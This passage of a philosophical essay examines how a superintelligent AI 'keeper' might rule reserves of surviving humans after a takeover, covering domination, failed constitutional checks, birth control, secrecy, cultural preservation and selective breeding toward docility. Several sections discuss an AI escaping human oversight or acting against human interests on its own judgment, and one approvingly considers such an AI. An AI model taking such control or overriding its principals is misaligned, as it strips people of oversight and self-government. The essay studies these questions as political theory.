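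Luck's main comparison is with God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would also fail Sparrow's tests, so anyone who accepts the argument should hope that there is no God. Luck thinks that people who find this hard to accept should reject the argument's first step and stop wanting complete freedom. He imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that sets out to destroy or dominate every alien civilisation that might threaten it. A friendly AI that could never act against human interests would have to let this happen. Luck prefers an AI that could act against those interests and would stop the attacks. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is the most they can have under a power that interferes only when that is right.

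This example justifies much less control than most keepers would have. Stopping a massacre protects outsiders, but ten thousand people surrounded by superintelligent machines threaten hardly anyone. A keeper might be right to forbid them dangerous weapons, but that wouldn't justify arranging their marriages or editing their schoolbooks. The people would also have trouble finding out whether the keeper interfered only when it should. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

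### A constitution or a way out

A keeper could adopt a constitution promising to limit its own power. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, doubts that this would be enough, because the usual ways of controlling rulers assume that rulers and ruled are roughly equal in intelligence. For example, legislators control a central bank by checking inflation, questioning its officials and replacing them. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. But all three require the overseers to judge the ruler's performance, so they fail together if the ruler is vastly more intelligent than its overseers. People might have a legal right to switch their keeper off but no practical way to do it. Rost therefore thinks that permanent domination of this kind calls for new political theory rather than better-designed institutions.

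A constitution could also lose its force without anyone breaking it. Rost describes three ways for a superior AI's powers to grow: people hand it more tasks because it does them well, it takes over in an emergency, or the limits of its job are unclear. All three could happen on a reserve after one epidemic. The residents ask the keeper to run their hospital, and it does the job so well that nobody trains as a doctor again. Since diet affects health, it then takes charge of school meals.

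Rost still suggests that any workable arrangement would need several AIs that check one another. These checks would help the residents most if one AI followed their instructions and was strong enough to resist the others. Otherwise the AIs might protect their interests from one another and leave humans out, as they could with property rights.

The right to leave would help too, if people had somewhere to go. In Thompson's model of machine rulers, a machine demanded less from people who could move to a rival's territory. But moving between two reserves with the same keeper would change little. Even with several keepers, leaving would be hard for someone whose language was spoken only by a few thousand people on her own reserve.

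### Is comfort enough?

Some people would accept the loss of independence. According to Luck, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has said people want to be "the family pet" and have someone take care of them all the time. The forum essay *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* suggests more cautiously that individual humans may still thrive in a world dominated by AI, because they could share in its enormous wealth.

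In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, the computer scientist Matt Jones (2026) compared five models of comfortable life. He mostly discussed products that people already use or soon could, such as sensors that monitor older people at home. The last column of the table applies his models to a reserve.

| Model | How people live with AI | A reserve of this kind |
|---|---|---|
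| Dog | AI provides food, health care and company, and people stop providing for themselves | Everything is free, and residents decide very little |
| Cat | AI helps without supervising, and people can refuse or leave | The keeper helps on request and leaves the gate open |
| Reptile | People choose freely within limits that someone else designed | Residents govern themselves on a list of permitted subjects |
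| Bird | People stay creative and intelligent inside a system too rigid for them | The university is excellent, but graduates have nothing to run |
| Fish | AI engineers the whole environment, which is healthy until something fails | Residents live in a sealed space habitat |

Jones prefers what he calls "human re-wilding", giving people back the capacity to choose even if they choose inefficiently. His team at Swansea University worked with older people on a system that gave them the data from their own homes as heatmaps, physical objects and AI-generated stories. It let them interpret the data themselves and didn't send reports on them to outsiders. A keeper could likewise tell residents that their wells were turning salty and let them decide what to do. The cat's life seems the best of the five, although the cat can come and go only while its owner leaves the flap unlocked.

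The capability approach, as used in *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), offers a way to judge which restrictions matter. It evaluates a life by what a person is really free to do and be, as well as by how satisfied she feels. On this approach, domination wrongs people even if they benefit, because it treats them as instruments. Limiting a choice is harmless only if the choice is insignificant and makes no difference to people's real freedoms or their idea of a good life. A keeper would wrong people by deciding who could have children, but probably not by deciding the width of the roads.

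Comfort still matters a great deal. For most of history, nearly half of all children died before adulthood, and few parents would accept that in exchange for independence. But a keeper could provide vaccines without choosing people's spouses. The need for comfort therefore justifies control only where people's own choices cause serious harm. Residents' reports that they were happy would not be enough to justify control either, because a sufficiently persuasive keeper could make them happy with almost anything.

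### What a keeper would have to decide

Even a keeper that wanted to interfere as little as possible would have to choose whom to save if it could save only 100,000 of eight billion people. A lottery would give everyone the same one-in-80,000 chance. But if it drew individuals, a survivor with 200 friends and relatives would have only about a one-in-400 chance of seeing any of them again. If it drew 20 towns of 5,000 people instead, each person's chance would be the same, and the survivors would keep their families and neighbours (own arithmetic). Choosing people for their talent or health might produce a more capable population, but the reserve would then begin with a judgement about whose life was worth saving.

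The next decision is about births. A stable population of 100,000 people who live to 80 has 1,250 births a year. If women wanted three children each, the population would double in about 60 years, so the keeper would have to provide more land or limit births. Providing land is clearly better if the keeper can spare it. If it can't, residents could at least decide for themselves how to share the limited number of births. Too few births would be a harder problem. With 1.4 children per woman, only about 26,000 people would remain after a century (own arithmetic, ignoring the delay while older generations live out their lives). The keeper could help parents or bring in people from other reserves, but forcing people to have children would sacrifice their freedom to keep the population going.

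The keeper would also control what people knew. It might hide the takeover to spare them grief, or even hide its own existence, like Tegmark's "Protector God". But people can't contest a power they don't know about, so secrecy would remove even the limited control a constitution might give them. A keeper could reasonably tell young children less than adults, as parents do, but lying to everyone for centuries would be much harder to defend.

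The hardest decision is whether people may enhance themselves or build new AI systems. A keeper has reason to forbid both, since either could produce a rival. But if Rost is right, people can't control a keeper vastly more intelligent than they are, and enhancement or their own AI might be the only way to narrow the gap. A ban on both would then make the domination permanent. The keeper might compromise by allowing AI advisers that could explain its decisions to residents but not design weapons, or by letting enhanced people leave and join machine society. Residents would have to trust that the keeper hadn't tampered with the advisers.

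### Archives, performances and living customs

A keeper that wanted to preserve human culture could mean three different things by that. If a village sang a certain song at funerals, the keeper could store a perfect recording of it, have villagers sing it every afternoon for visiting machines, or leave them to sing it when somebody died. In the last case, the villagers might add a verse, borrow a tune from the next valley, or stop singing the song altogether.

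International agreements on heritage favour the last of these. The treaty on intangible cultural heritage, reproduced in UNESCO's *Basic Texts of the 2003 Convention* (2018), covers practices, knowledge and skills rather than buildings. It defines this heritage as something that communities recognise as their own and constantly recreate as their surroundings and history change. Safeguarding it includes teaching and reviving it as well as documenting it. Governments must try to involve the people who practise a tradition in managing it. ICOMOS, an international body of heritage professionals, treats archives and documents as things associated with a living culture.

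*The Spirit of the Convention* (Jacobs, 2016) reports that the treaty's governing committee endorsed twelve ethical principles in December 2015. One, in the wording that China Daily (2015) printed, is that each community should assess the value of its own heritage, which "should not be subject to external judgements of value or worth". Another is that concerns about authenticity should not hinder safeguarding. A keeper that corrected the villagers whenever they changed the song would break both.

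The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) recognizes the right of indigenous peoples to determine their political status, pursue their own cultural development, and decide who belongs to them. The declaration isn't a binding treaty, and it leaves existing states in place, so the self-government it describes happens within a state's territory. That makes it a useful comparison for a reserve for humans kept by machines. Applied there, it means that the residents decide what counts as the continuation of their culture. If they all give up their ancestors' religion, the culture has changed, and the keeper has no right to restore the religion.

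In *Multiculturalism*, Jürgen Habermas gives a reason for leaving this to the residents. He argues that people who have to obey the law are autonomous only if they can also see themselves as its authors. Welfare programmes for women sometimes relied on officials' ideas of what women needed, and so reinforced the stereotypes that held them back. In his view, the people affected have to argue in public about their own needs. Amy Gutmann's preface to the same book reports that he also objects to preserving cultures as if they were endangered species. Young villagers, unlike rare plants, can decide that they want a different way of life.

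People within a community also disagree. Elders may want every child to learn the old language when the children don't, and a custom may be cruel to some of the people who live under it. The UNESCO treaty covers only heritage that is compatible with human rights, so a keeper that followed it wouldn't have to support a custom of marrying off young girls. It could protect the girls without taking over the village, by making sure anyone could move to another town and stopping people who tried to keep them from leaving.

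### Whose cultures would survive

If 100,000 survivors shared the world's 7,000 or so languages equally, each language would have about 14 speakers, and nearly all would soon disappear. Twenty towns of 5,000 people could keep at most 20 languages in daily use, so the keeper would have to leave out almost every language, however it chose the towns.

A lottery that gave every person the same chance would favour large cultures. A language spoken by 80 million people, 1% of humanity, would have about an 18% chance of getting at least one town (own arithmetic), and one with 5,000 speakers would have almost none. To maximise variety, a keeper might instead choose one town from each of 20 language families. This would save some small peoples, but only one language from the Indo-European family, which includes English, Hindi and Spanish and has nearly half the world's people as native speakers.

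Choosing the "best" cultures would break the principle against outside judgements of worth. UNESCO has a similar difficulty on a smaller scale, because governments nominate traditions for its lists and a committee of governments decides which to include. A tradition left off those lists can still carry on, whereas one that a keeper left out would survive only in recordings. The lottery is the fairest way to treat individuals, and it doesn't require the keeper to rank cultures. But it would probably lose most of the variety that makes human culture worth preserving.

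### Selecting people until only a likeness remains

A keeper could also change the people themselves, even if it never intended to replace them. Suppose that it limits births and gives permits to the residents who cause the least trouble, so that the least docile 30% have no children. The parents of the next generation are then about half a standard deviation more docile than average. Suppose also that 40% of the variation in docility is genetic, a share known as its heritability. The standard formula for selective breeding is

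change per generation = heritability × how far the parents differ from the average

This gives 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2 standard deviations per generation. After 20 generations, about 600 years, the average resident would be four standard deviations more docile, a level only about one person in 30,000 reaches today (own arithmetic). Real populations would probably change more slowly as genetic variation ran out. But nobody would notice much change from one generation to the next, and the keeper might believe throughout that it was only rewarding good behaviour.

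Soares expects a superintelligence to prefer a facsimile of humanity to real humans. Selection of this kind could turn real humans into such a facsimile, even though each generation would be the children of the last. The keeper could do this faster by using schools to teach every child to want what the keeper wants.

The declaration's principle suggests judging a change in people by whether they chose it themselves. Keeping them exactly as they are now can't be the standard, because they would change without a keeper too. If residents decided to make their children calmer, that could be part of their own history, while the same change made by a keeper would be closer to domestication. The distinction is hard to apply when the keeper can persuade people to choose whatever it likes. Residents would be safer if the keeper didn't reward good behaviour with birth permits or write the only textbooks.

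### One reserve under two sets of rules

Suppose 100,000 people live on a reserve that has no room for more, and the keeper could run it in two ways. To give close management an advantage, suppose people live 30 years longer under it.

| | Managed reserve | Charter reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Average lifespan | 110 years | 80 years |
| Births | The keeper chooses the parents of about 900 children a year | Residents decide how to share 1,250 births a year |
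| History | Lessons leave out the takeover | Residents can read all the records |
| Customs | Residents perform them in their original form | Residents may change or drop them |
| Leaving | Nobody may leave | Anyone may move to a reserve with a different keeper |
| Keeper's veto | Covers every decision | Covers only weapons and self-improving AI |
| Enforcement | None | A second machine takes instructions from residents and can resist the keeper |

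If only welfare matters, the managed reserve is probably better. Over a thousand years, each reserve would contain 100 million years of human life, divided among about 900,000 people on the managed reserve and 1.25 million on the charter reserve (own arithmetic). On the total view, the better reserve is therefore the one with the happier average year. Managed residents are healthier, and if they never learn what they are missing, they may well be happier too.

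The charter does better under the capability approach because its residents can choose whether to have children (within the limit on births), find out how they came to be there, and leave. Managed residents can do none of these. The ban on self-improving AI is still a serious restriction, because it closes one of the few ways to become less dependent on machines.

Neither reserve fully passes Pettit's test. Managed residents have no control over the keeper. Charter residents have some, but it depends on the second machine, which could also turn against them. But Luck notes that Pettit allows for degrees of domination, and by that measure the charter is far better. It also comes close to Luck's optimal freedom, since its vetoes mostly prevent harm to others.

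The managed reserve would preserve more old songs in their original form. After 500 years, residents under the charter might have forgotten half of them and changed the rest beyond recognition. Under UNESCO's definition, though, the changed songs would be living heritage, and the unchanged ones would be closer to a performance. The charter also comes closer to meeting the 2007 declaration because residents run their own affairs, although they never agreed to the keeper or to the size of the reserve.

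The managed reserve is safer in one respect, because the keeper can always order more births. Charter residents might choose small families until their towns emptied. But they would be less likely to evolve into something other than human, because nobody would be choosing which of them had children.

If its managed residents seemed content, a keeper could open the records, unlock the gate, give them a machine of their own and let them vote on the rules. Some might be horrified, and some would leave. If the rest voted to keep the matchmaking and the daily performances, and could change their minds later, they would have authored those rules in Habermas's sense.
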